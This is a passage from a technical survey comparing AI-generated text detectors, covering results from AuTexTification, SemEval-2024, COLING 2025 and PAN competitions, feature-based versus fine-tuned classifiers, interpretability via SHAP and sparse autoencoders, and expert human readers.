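The AuTexTification competition covered English and Spanish. In *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023*, Sarvazyan, González and colleagues (2023) report that it used more than 160,000 texts from five domains (tweets, reviews, news, legal documents and how-to articles) and drew 175 runs from 36 teams. Three domains supplied the training texts and the other two supplied the test texts, according to ODESIA's *AuTexTification*, a task description on a Spanish evaluation portal.

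*I've Seen Things You Machines Wouldn't Believe* (Przybyła, Duran-Silva and Egea-Gómez, 2023) describes the system that won the human-or-machine task in both languages. This hybrid detector's main input is the predictability of each token. For English, it runs up to 128 tokens of a text through four GPT-2 models of different sizes. At each position, it takes from each model the log-probability of the actual token, the log-probability of the most likely token, and the entropy of the prediction. If a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the text contains the second, these numbers are −1.20, −0.51 and 0.90.

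Four models therefore supply 12 numbers per token, and a thirteenth marks whether the position holds a token, since many texts are shorter than 128 tokens. Przybyła and colleagues add the logarithm of the word's frequency in Google Books and a 1 or 0 for whether a grammar checker kept or changed the word. An LSTM reads these per-token values in both directions and outputs 128 numbers. A RoBERTa model processes the text and adds its pooled representation of 768 numbers, and a linear layer uses all 896 to classify the text. RoBERTa stays fixed for the first five passes through the training data, while the new parts of the network learn from scratch. Training then updates the whole network at a much lower learning rate.

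This system reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 in English, and a version without the word frequency and grammar features came second with 0.74. In Spanish, the full system scored 0.71, slightly ahead of the organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa at 0.69. No baseline made the top ten in English, where the tenth-placed system scored 0.71.

The team also entered a detector closer to the feature-based kind, a random forest that combined about 165 linguistic features with the output of a small network trained on token probabilities. It came twelfth in English with 0.70. Przybyła and colleagues tested the forest without that network only on the labelled data, which they split so that each test used new topics. It scored 0.74, compared with 0.84 for fine-tuned RoBERTa, 0.85 for token probabilities alone, and 0.93 for RoBERTa with token probabilities. Adding word frequency and grammar features to that last combination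 left the score at 0.93 in this test but raised it by 7 points in the competition. They suggest that these features help against overfitting. If so, testing on a random or even a topic-based split of the training data can fail to show that a feature is useful in a new domain.

### SemEval-2024 Task 8

The next year's competition separated the training and test genres more cleanly. All English systems in *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) trained on about 120,000 texts from the five domains of M4 and were tested on 34,272 student essays, a genre missing from the training data. GPT-4, one of the six generators in the test, was also missing from training. About 125 teams entered and were ranked by accuracy. The share of human essays flagged, shown in the table, is calculated from the precision and recall in the official results.

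| Entry | Rank | Kind | Accuracy | Machine essays caught | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genaios | 1 | Transformer on token probabilities | 96.9% | 98.0% | 4.4% |
| USTC-BUPT | 2 | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.1% | 96.9% | 4.8% |
| Organisers' baseline | – | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 88.5% | 84.0% | 6.6% |
| TrustAI | 20 | Classical classifiers | 87.0% | 85.5% | 11.4% |
| Collectivized Semantics | 62 | Fine-tuned pretrained model | 75.4% | 99.4% | 51.2% |
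| Groningen F | 86 | Feature-based | 69.0% | 65.6% | 27.2% |

Genaios ran four LLaMA-2 models over each text, recorded the log-probability and entropy of every token, and fed these numbers to a transformer trained on the labels. The design closely resembles STADEE, with much larger scoring models. Sarvazyan, who had led the overview of AuTexTification a year earlier, is the first author of the Genaios paper. (One entry scored higher, at 97.5 per cent, but its file had the wrong name and the organisers counted it as unofficial.)

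USTC-BUPT got almost the same accuracy from RoBERTa by training it to ignore where a text came from. The team added a second output that learns to predict the text's domain. During training, the error signal from this output changes sign before it reaches the rest of the model, so RoBERTa learns to discard information that reveals the domain. Wang and colleagues report a gain of about 8 points over plain RoBERTa, which is good evidence that plain fine-tuning had been relying on domain-specific cues.

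*Groningen Team F at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Donker, Overbeek and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that used only feature-based classifiers. It reports an accuracy of 74 per cent, but the official ranking lists 69.0. The two figures may come from different runs, because only a team's last submission counted. Either way, the entry was more than 20 points behind the winner and at least 14 behind the RoBERTa baseline. The gap was similar on a harder task, naming which of five generators, or a person, had written an essay. Groningen F scored 61 per cent, the baseline 75, and an ensemble of fine-tuned models won with 91.

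But this entry is a poor measure of how well feature-based detectors can perform. TrustAI came within 2 points of the baseline. Wang and colleagues describe it as a combination of Naive Bayes, LightGBM (a relative of XGBoost) and a linear classifier, but they also list a fine-tuned pretrained model among its methods, so it may not be purely feature-based.

Fine-tuning did not guarantee a good result either. Only 15 teams beat the baseline, including PetKaz, which combined RoBERTa with linguistic features. The fine-tuned entry halfway down the ranking flagged half of the human essays as machine-generated, and RoBERTa made the same mistake on new human texts in *M4GT-Bench*. Four other teams from the University of Groningen used pretrained language models and scored between 52.5 and 63.7 per cent, all below their colleagues who used hand-designed features.

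### The COLING 2025 task

For *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*, Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues (2025) merged HC3, *M4GT-Bench* and *MAGE* into an English training set of about 611,000 texts and barred teams from using anything else. The 73,941 test texts came from other collections, including essays for the IELTS English exam, peer reviews, a mixed collection called CUDRT, and MixSet, which contains text that both people and models had worked on. The 36 teams were scored on macro-F1.

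The organisers' fine-tuned RoBERTa was 96.2 per cent accurate on held-out texts from the training collections but 74.9 per cent accurate on the test, which shows how much the test differed from the training data. Its macro-F1 on the test was 73.4. Advacheck won with a macro-F1 of 83.1, using a DeBERTa fine-tuned to predict a text's domain as well as whether it was written by a human or a machine. USTC-BUPT's method did the opposite and trained the model to ignore the domain. The next two teams fine-tuned a small Qwen model and RoBERTa and finished within 0.3 points of Advacheck.

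A breakdown by source makes the win look narrower:

| Test source | Advacheck, accuracy | RoBERTa baseline, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| IELTS essays | 89.9% | 63.4% |
| CUDRT | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| MixSet | 48.0% | 62.0% |

Advacheck's whole advantage comes from peer reviews and student essays, two genres that were in the training set. It did worse than the baseline on the other two sources. The two lowest-ranked teams scored above 80 per cent on MixSet, which surprised Wang and colleagues. A likely reason is that 83 per cent of MixSet's texts are labelled as machine-generated, so a detector that flags nearly everything would score about the same.

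Wang and colleagues describe 13 of the English systems, all of which use a pretrained language model, so the competition has no feature-based entry to compare with the winner. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* later compared its own feature-based classifiers with the results on this leaderboard and PAN's.

Team Grape's ensemble of fine-tuned models won the multilingual track with a score of 79.2, compared with 74.2 for a fine-tuned XLM-R. Nota AI, in third place, switched to a detector that included token probabilities whenever a text was in a language missing from training. This detector was more accurate than XLM-R in three of the six new languages (Kazakh, Norwegian and Hebrew) and less accurate in Vietnamese, Hindi and Japanese.

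### PAN's Voight-Kampff task

PAN is a long-running series of competitions in stylometry and text forensics. Its detection task, “Voight-Kampff”, is named after a fictional polygraph-like test that tells humans from replicants (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 edition, which drew 24 teams.

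The training set had 23,707 passages of 19th-century fiction, essays and news, with machine versions from various generators. Most test texts came from the same kinds of source, but many were disguised. The organisers told models to write like a seven-year-old or to start every sentence with an alliteration, ran some texts through paraphrasing software, and added texts that participants in a partner competition had designed to fool detectors. Teams submitted finished software, which was run on the hidden texts. Each entry's final score is the mean of AUROC, F1 and three other measures, averaged over the parts of the test set.

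| Entry | Kind | AUROC | F1 | Mean score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mdok, 1st | Fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.006 |
| 4th place | Correlations between word sequences and documents | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.082 |
| 7th place | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.931 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.062 |
| Baseline | Support vector machine on word frequencies | 0.963 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.106 |
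| 13th place | Stylometric features and word frequencies | 0.941 | 0.892 | 0.901 | 0.029 |
| 21st place | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| Baseline | Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.827 | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.263 |
| 24th place | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.157 |

The F1 scores of mdok (98.9 per cent), the support vector machine (90.4) and Binoculars (86.6) are in the order that the common claim predicts, but F1 is a bad guide here because several parts of the test set consist mostly or entirely of machine text. The RoBERTa entry in 21st place flagged every human text as machine-generated and still had a higher F1 than the support vector machine.

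The baseline did much better on AUROC. It is a support vector machine that uses only the weighted frequencies of 1,000 sequences of one to four words, yet among the competing systems only mdok ranked the texts better. One entry tied with the baseline, with identical scores on every measure. The baseline's mean score equalled that of a fine-tuned BERT, and the entries from second to ninth place were within 0.007 of one another, so fine-tuned models other than mdok had hardly any lead over word counts. The fourth-place entry appears to be the best feature-based one, and its team also supplied a fine-tuned RoBERTa for comparison.

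Dominik Macko built mdok from a language model with 14 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as RoBERTa's base version. Updating all 14 billion would take a great deal of memory, so Macko used QLoRA, which stores the original weights at low precision, keeps them fixed, and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, which has 25 million weights, thin matrices of 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000 would have 2 × 5,000 × 16 = 160,000 numbers to train, or 0.64 per cent as many.

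Macko also replaced some characters in part of the training data with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", a known trick for fooling detectors. To choose among the trained models, Macko tested them on 2,000 texts in seven languages, sampled from 18 other detection datasets, instead of on texts that resembled the training data. Bevendorff and colleagues credit these two steps for the result. They don't report results without these steps, so the size of the model may also explain part of the lead. The system withstood every disguise except the paraphrasing software. It missed 42 per cent of the paraphrased texts, although the software had reduced some of them to near-gibberish.

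PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers told the generators to imitate a specific human author. The word-frequency baseline still had a mean score of 0.978 on the validation texts, against 0.877 for Binoculars. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) gives official results for a system that combines a fine-tuned DeBERTa, LightGBM with 44 stylometric features, and a support vector machine on word and character sequences. The system came seventh with a mean score of 0.887. It scored 0.979 on the 2025 test, so the new texts were considerably harder for it.

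Condrey did better in another of that year's PAN competitions, where teams had to decide whether a person or a model had written the solution to a problem. The training solutions were all in mathematics, but 84 per cent of the test solutions were in other subjects, mainly business. Condrey's LightGBM classifier, which used 30 features, scored a macro-F1 of 0.886 on the validation texts and 0.690 on the test. During development, Condrey had removed a feature that checked for the heading "Final Answer", which occurred in 94 per cent of the training examples and none of the test ones.

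The winning system prompted two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to identify who had written each solution, and used LightGBM only when their answers differed. It scored 0.85 and beat eight other teams. Neither Claude model was trained for the task, so this approach is neither fine-tuned nor feature-based.

### The pattern across years

No purely feature-based detector won any of these competitions. The 2025 winners, Advacheck and mdok, were fine-tuned models. The 2023 and 2024 winners used token probabilities, a hand-chosen measurement, but had a neural network find patterns in their sequence. Przybyła and colleagues combined that network with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, while Genaios did not. These wins are evidence against reducing a text to a few averages more than against choosing in advance what a detector measures.

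Plain fine-tuning did worse than one would expect from the list of winners. The organisers' RoBERTa scored 8 points below the SemEval winner and 10 below the COLING winner, and at PAN an ordinary fine-tuned BERT only tied with a detector based on word frequencies. Several of the strongest fine-tuned entries guarded against learning the quirks of the training set by hiding the domain from the model, damaging the training text, or choosing the final model on outside data. Feature-based entries did best at PAN, where most of the test sources were familiar, and a feature-only entry did badly on SemEval's new genre. But those entries used different features and came from different teams, so the change of genre may not be the only reason for the difference.

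## What each kind of detector responds to

A leaderboard ranks detectors but doesn't show what evidence they used. Feature-based detectors are easier to examine because each input is a named feature. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, by Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, examines several of these detectors, trained on data from the PAN and COLING competitions.

They started with 38 features for length, vocabulary, readability, syntax, discourse and sentiment, and used XGBoost to choose the 30 most useful for each collection. They then trained four classifiers on each collection and tested each classifier on both collections. The table gives F1 scores.

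| Trained on | Classifier | Tested on PAN | Tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 |
| PAN | XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 |
| PAN | Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 |
| PAN | Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 |
| COLING | Support vector machine | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| COLING | XGBoost | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| COLING | Random forest | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| COLING | Logistic regression | 82.8 | 75.5 |

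XGBoost lost the most when it was moved from PAN to COLING, dropping 30 points. Logistic regression dropped 19 points and ended up 9 points ahead of XGBoost. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned patterns specific to one collection instead of signs of machine authorship.

A processing error may explain part of the fall. The most influential feature on PAN was part-of-speech diversity, the entropy of a text's grammatical tags. It averages 2.2 to 2.3 on PAN but 12.0 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits requires at least 4,096 different tags, and English taggers use a few dozen, so the researchers probably calculated this feature differently for the two collections. Human texts had higher values than machine texts on PAN, so a classifier trained there would count this feature as strong evidence of human authorship for every COLING text.

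### Dividing a prediction among the features

To find out which features mattered, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings according to what each member adds. For feature i, it is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is the set of features that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only those features are known.

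Suppose a detector's average output is 0.60. Knowing a text's paragraph count raises it to 0.80, knowing its compression ratio raises it to 0.65, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. Paragraph count adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.225. The compression ratio adds 0.05 or 0.10, so its SHAP value is 0.075. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between this prediction and the average one. A large SHAP value means the detector relies on that feature, but the feature may not distinguish human from machine writing in other data.

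On COLING, these two features dominated. The compression ratio is the size of a text after compression with the gzip program divided by its original size, so repetitive texts have low ratios. Pudasaini and colleagues broke down 10,000 verdicts by their COLING random forest:

| Text and verdict | Number | Median paragraphs | Mean compression ratio | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, flagged | 6,141 | 1 | 0.535 | 243 |
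| Machine, missed | 139 | 3 | 0.724 | 177 |
| Human, flagged | 2,753 | 1 | 0.574 | 221 |
| Human, cleared | 967 | 17 | 0.628 | 421 |

The forest had largely learned to label text without paragraph breaks as machine-written. Whether a stored text keeps those breaks depends heavily on who collected it and how, as with the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts. The compression ratio is more closely related to style, but it also depends on length, because short texts contain fewer repetitions for gzip to compress.

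### What an F1 of 0.81 can hide

The same table shows that the forest flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, or 74 per cent, as machine-written. Its F1 is still 0.81, because 63 per cent of the texts are machine-written and it caught nearly all of those. Flagging every text would have given an F1 of 0.77.

Pudasaini and colleagues report that their COLING result would have placed seventh in the competition. But the organisers ranked teams by macro-F1, which also counts how well a detector recognises human texts. The macro-F1 calculated from the paper's table is about 0.60, below the 0.734 of the organisers' RoBERTa. The paper may also not have used the official test texts, since 62.8 per cent of the texts in its table are machine-generated, close to the 62.4 per cent in COLING's public development set. The organisers' RoBERTa was 96.2 per cent accurate on that development set, compared with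 71.1 per cent for the forest on the texts in the paper's table.

The claim of second place at PAN has a similar problem. The support vector machine's error rates, 6.03 per cent on human texts and 2.03 per cent on machine texts, match 77 errors out of 1,277 and 47 out of 2,312, which are the class sizes of PAN's public validation set. The competing teams were scored on the hidden test set, which contained many disguised texts, so an F1 of 97.3 on the validation set can't be ranked against their scores.

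Pudasaini and colleagues also tested their best classifier from each collection on 2,038 texts from models released after both collections were complete. The PAN classifier missed 0.4 per cent of the texts by Gemini 3 Pro, 0.8 per cent of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and 23 per cent of those by GPT-5.2. The COLING classifier missed 18 per cent of the Gemini texts and about 3.5 per cent of those by the other two models. The test included no human texts, so the low miss rates may just mean that the classifiers tend to flag any text as machine-generated. The reversal between Gemini and GPT-5.2 is more informative because it suggests that each classifier had learned patterns that only some generators share.

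### Signals that recur across generators

Features can still carry evidence that works on new texts. Pudasaini and colleagues combined their four PAN classifiers and got an F1 of 94.6 on a third collection, built for Ghostbuster, compared with 64.0 for the support vector machine alone. The 30 features must have contained evidence that the support vector machine did not use.

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues make a stronger case for features in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*. They trained a gradient-boosted classifier, similar to XGBoost, on short sequences of characters, words and part-of-speech tags. A tag sequence records grammar without vocabulary, so "the old house" and "a new idea" both become determiner, adjective, noun. On HC3, the classifier's F1 was 96.7, below the best published neural result of 99.8. On a collection of student essays, its F1 was 98.7, above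 the neural result of 96.9. The neural scores came from other papers, so the test conditions may differ.

They found no significant loss in new domains for the largest model of each of seven families, but the classifier caught far fewer machine texts when the generator was new. Baidya and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuned models had more trouble with new domains than with new generators. McGovern and colleagues call the pattern a fingerprint because models of different sizes in the same family, such as LLaMA, often use nouns, verbs and other parts of speech at similar frequencies. Chat models were slightly closer to people in these frequencies than base models were, yet they were easier to detect, so detecting them must depend on more than how often each part of speech appears.

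*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) compared the grammar and rhetoric of human texts with those of texts by GPT-4o and Llama 3 models. It used 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber devised to describe variation in English. Each model continued a 500-word human opening for another 500 words. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "echoing through the hall" in "the door slammed, echoing through the hall", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, nouns such as "investigation" formed from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often.

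A random forest with these features could identify which of six models, or a person, had written a text 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing. In *llm style*, a page of notes, Reinhart adds that the models kept to a dense, academic style even when the prompt was fiction or a television script. This style could help a detector in several genres, but only if its feature list includes the relevant grammar, such as participial clauses, which most of the shorter lists in detection research leave out.

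Shan, Lee and Hao tested how stable the signals are in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They collected about 45,000 human and machine texts from eight generators and five domains, and trained logistic regressions on 14 features. To measure a feature's importance, they shuffled its values in the training texts, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy fell. They repeated this for each domain, each generator and the whole collection, 14 conditions in all. Vocabulary richness was among the five most important features in 13 conditions, and word entropy in 12. Machine texts scored higher on both features.

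Text from some models was harder to detect. Accuracy was 92 to 99 per cent for seven of the eight generators but 79 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test of newer commercial models, it was 82 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 79 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini.

*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) also reports strong results across models and domains, using classifiers with up to 284 features. According to a summary by Stanislav Kirichenko, lexical density was the only group of features that remained stable across 27 models and ten domains. But lexical density contributed little in the study by Shan and colleagues. Features carried a signal in both studies, but the most dependable ones differed, so it is hard to recommend a short, permanent list.

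### Text that a model only edited

Shan and colleagues also had three models edit 1,000 human texts with 31 different prompts. Vocabulary richness barely rose, and entropy fell slightly, whereas it had risen in generated text. Lexical density changed the most, falling by 3.1 standard deviations.

That effect is measured in standard deviations of the change from each original to its edited version, so a large value doesn't necessarily give a detector an easy cue. Suppose editing lowers the share of content words by 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and human texts differ from one another by 6 points. The effect is then 3 standard deviations, but most edited texts remain well within the human range. A researcher can see the change clearly by comparing both versions, which a detector can't do because it has only the edited text.

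Shan and colleagues compared their features with EditLens, a language model fine-tuned to estimate how much AI has edited a text. The table gives AUROC.

| Texts to separate | 14 features | EditLens, RoBERTa version | EditLens, Llama version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and generated | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human and edited | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Edited and generated | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The second row is direct evidence that a fine-tuned model can catch something a feature list misses. But this list has only 14 features and leaves out some obvious candidates, such as counts of adjectives and pronouns. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even when a model made minimal edits, it used 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns. Adding these two counts might close part of the gap.

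The features did better in the third comparison, perhaps partly because the regression was trained on texts from this collection, while EditLens had been trained beforehand for a different task.

### The same generator under different instructions

A text's score can change with the instructions the writer received, even when the writer stays the same. Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* studied this with 1,882 Russian documents. Four generators carried out 45 writing tasks under three kinds of instruction, ranging from a neutral technical brief to a request to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Kirichenko scored the results with a hand-weighted index of features, a classifier trained on the same features, a zero-shot score and a language model acting as judge.

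Changing the instructions lowered the machine-likeness score on the first three measures and raised it on the fourth. All four shifts were statistically significant. The same change in a text can therefore make it look more human to one detector and more machine-like to another, even though a machine wrote both versions.

Individual features can also reverse direction. Kirichenko cites work by Fredrick and Craven in which machine text had a richer or poorer vocabulary than human text depending on which human group it was compared with. For example, a generator's vocabulary might look limited next to professional journalists' writing but rich next to hurried forum posts. This could explain some of the disagreement about vocabulary in earlier studies.

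The Russian collection also let detectors rely on a document's source. A classifier given only the source had a median AUROC of 1.0000, so any feature that revealed the source also revealed whether a person or a machine wrote the document. In another test, removing the emphasis markers changed which lines the software treated as headings, even though the full text stayed the same. Every model to which the test applied switched from confidently classifying the text as machine-written to classifying it as human-written.

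### Inside a fine-tuned detector

Researchers can translate a fine-tuned detector's internal vectors into something close to a list of named inputs, which the detector itself lacks. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) did this for a detector they made by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, on COLING's training texts.

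A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector x as a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from the list. Its training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries. Each entry ideally ends up responding to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a kind of punctuation. Dugan and colleagues kept the highest value that each entry reached anywhere in a document, then trained a logistic regression on those values. A cue that occurs only once can therefore count fully.

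For comparison, they trained another logistic regression on more than 930 hand-designed features for punctuation, grammar, function words, emojis and transition words. They also applied autoencoders to the original Gemma, before any fine-tuning for detection. The table gives AUROC. For the peer reviews, they trained all three detectors on human reviews and reviews by Llama 3.1.

| Test texts | 930 hand-designed features | Fine-tuned Gemma | Autoencoder features, original Gemma |
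|---|---|---|---|
| COLING development set (familiar) | 0.819 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| COLING test set | 0.777 | 0.856 | 0.942 |
| RAID, without attacks | 0.775 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Peer reviews by GPT-4o | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.996 |
| Peer reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.952 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Peer reviews by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.967 | 0.833 | 0.985 |

On varied texts, the hand-designed features missed something that Gemma could use. A tree-based classifier might have made better use of these features, but the first and last columns both come from logistic regressions, so the difference between them must lie in the inputs. Fine-tuned Gemma's F1 lead over the hand-designed features shrank from 20 points on the development set to 3 on the official test set.

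Fine-tuning does not seem to have supplied the missing information. On unfamiliar text, the original Gemma's features did better than the fine-tuned model, sometimes by a wide margin. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) similarly reports that a logistic regression on the internal vectors of language models can separate human from machine text, and that its score also rises with the amount of AI editing. Dugan and colleagues suggest that models learn features of AI text during pretraining. If so, fine-tuning mostly selects among features the model already represents, and it may select some that work only on the training collection.

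Dugan and colleagues had another language model describe each feature from examples, then discarded any feature whose description poorly predicted where it would be active. A classifier using only the remaining features of the fine-tuned Gemma had an F1 of 96.8 on the development set, compared with 98.0 for the detector itself.

Most of these descriptions are surprisingly mundane. For peer reviews, the cues included:

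| Cue | Human reviews containing it | Machine reviews containing it |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" in an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| A full stop or similar mark after a closing bracket | 45,779 | 30 |

(The machine reviews come from GPT-4o for the first two rows and Llama for the third.)

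These cues are easy to count, but few people would have thought to list them all. The 930 features don't include content words such as "thorough", for instance. The fine-tuned detector's advantage here comes more from finding many small, specific cues than from capturing something deep about how machines write. Some cues are specific to one generator. An opening square bracket in a list was common in Llama's reviews and almost absent from human ones. A detector that relies on such cues may well fail on Gemini's reviews, as the fine-tuned one did.

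For COLING, the list includes both features of style and traces of data collection. The words "the" and "on", instructions in manuals and the physical reactions of fictional characters pushed the fine-tuned detector towards labelling a text as machine-written. Wikipedia category tags, placeholders for web addresses and commas at the start of a line pushed it towards labelling a text as human-written. These last three show where a text came from but don't indicate who wrote it.

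The descriptions may make the cues look simpler than they are. One feature, described as the phrase "such as", raised the machine score, while another, described as "such as" introducing examples, lowered it by more. The detector may distinguish contexts that the descriptions do not, or the two effects may partly cancel. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions were accurate and the other half were too broad. A feature that is active for a word only in certain contexts can be described as if it were active for the word in general.

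They also checked whether the cues influenced the verdict. They had a language model rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time, then compared the change in score with the feature's calculated importance. For well-described features of the fine-tuned Gemma, the correlation was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.62 on COLING. The cues therefore affect the score, though their calculated importance is a rough guide on varied text.

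### Fine-tuned detectors on cleaned texts

Fine-tuned detectors can work without accidental differences in formatting. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) paired 12,000 human texts with machine texts on the same topics, using seven generators and six ways of prompting them. They requested texts of similar length and removed web addresses, headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Certainly!". Fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa models were still almost perfect on familiar text, but their accuracy on unfamiliar text could be very low, for example 57 per cent for detectors trained on scientific abstracts and tested on news.

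Xia and colleagues then looked for features that could explain these losses. For each of 80 features, they calculated a shift by subtracting the gap between human and machine texts in the test from the gap in training. If people used 4 more past-tense verbs per 100 words than the generator in training, but only 1 more in the test, the shift is 3. They correlated these shifts with the detectors' accuracy.

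When the generator changed, DeBERTa's accuracy correlated most strongly with past-tense verbs, at 0.42, which accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy. RoBERTa's accuracy correlated most strongly with the pronoun "it", at 0.39. Some narrower settings had much stronger correlations. On product reviews by Llama, DeBERTa's accuracy across different prompts had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of short sentences. But Xia and colleagues picked the best of 80 features for each of these settings, and each setting had only 36 accuracy figures, so chance alone could easily produce correlations above 0.4.

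Several features remained significant for new generators after a strict correction for multiple tests, but none did for new domains. The study can't establish that the detectors used any of these features, since a change in verb tense usually comes with many other changes. But the results make it plausible that fine-tuned models partly depend on surface properties that a feature list would measure. No single property explains their failures, and the two models seem to have learned different cues from the same texts.

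### What expert readers notice

People who read a lot of machine text are a useful third comparison because they can explain their verdicts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) had five people who regularly used language models for writing judge 300 articles, half of them machine-written. Each machine article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. The five people's majority vote was wrong on one article. Four other people, who rarely or never used such models for writing, did little better than chance on the first 60 articles.

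Russell and colleagues sorted the experts' written explanations by the kind of cue they mentioned:

| Kind of cue | Share of explanations | What the experts noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also", examples always in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few mistakes, few dashes |
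| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounds like the article itself |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explanation and irrelevant detail |

The first three rows overlap with existing feature lists, but the last three mostly don't. A feature list may count quotation marks, but it won't usually measure whether two people quoted in an article speak differently. Such a feature could compare the style of each quotation with that of the surrounding text. Originality and over-explanation are harder to measure because they depend on what a reader already knows or expects.

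Some of the cues were easy to measure once somebody had noticed them. One expert looked at people's names, and either Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's. Human journalists also kept writing "says", while the models varied it with "notes" and "explains".

The experts relied on different cues, which helps explain why their vote did better than most of them did individually. One expert treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer and caught only 17 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, while the other four caught at least 90 per cent. Among the automatic detectors, only Pangram, a commercial trained classifier, came close to the vote. It caught 99.3 per cent of machine articles with a false positive rate of 2.7 per cent in its better mode.

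Experts may use more cues than they report. Russell and colleagues turned the experts' cues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided them. The experts' majority vote still classified all 60 articles in that round correctly. Either o1-pro followed the guidebook imperfectly or the experts also used cues they had not written down. GPT-4o, used as a detector with the same guidebook, caught only 1 of the 30 disguised articles.

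*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach) reports a weaker version of this effect. Writers produced opinion pieces with a chatbot, and some were warned that a detector would scan the result. Judges asked to pick the human-written piece from each pair chose the warned writer's 54 per cent of the time, although the two groups did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. This could mean that readers respond to something outside the feature list. But the 1,999 judgements concern only 41 documents by 21 writers, and the significance test treats them as independent, so a few unusual pieces could have produced the whole effect.

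## Experiments that combine features with a fine-tuned model

A hybrid detector combines hand-designed features with the internal representation of a fine-tuned model, so it tests fairly directly whether the features contain information the model has missed. If the model already computes something equivalent to the features, adding them should make no difference. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) takes the more optimistic view that features such as punctuation and lexical diversity complement pretrained models, particularly in an ensemble.

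Adding features may improve results for at least three reasons. The features may supply evidence the model had not learned to use reliably, or never received because the text ran past its 512-token limit. They may act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting the quirks of its training texts. Or they may just push all the scores up or down.

AUROC helps to identify the last of these, because a uniform shift in scores leaves it unchanged. Switching off the features in a trained detector helps to tell the other two apart, because if the features improved the encoder during training, the benefit should remain without them. Both tests need a control, the same encoder trained on the same texts without the features.

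### Thirty features added to BERT and DeBERTa

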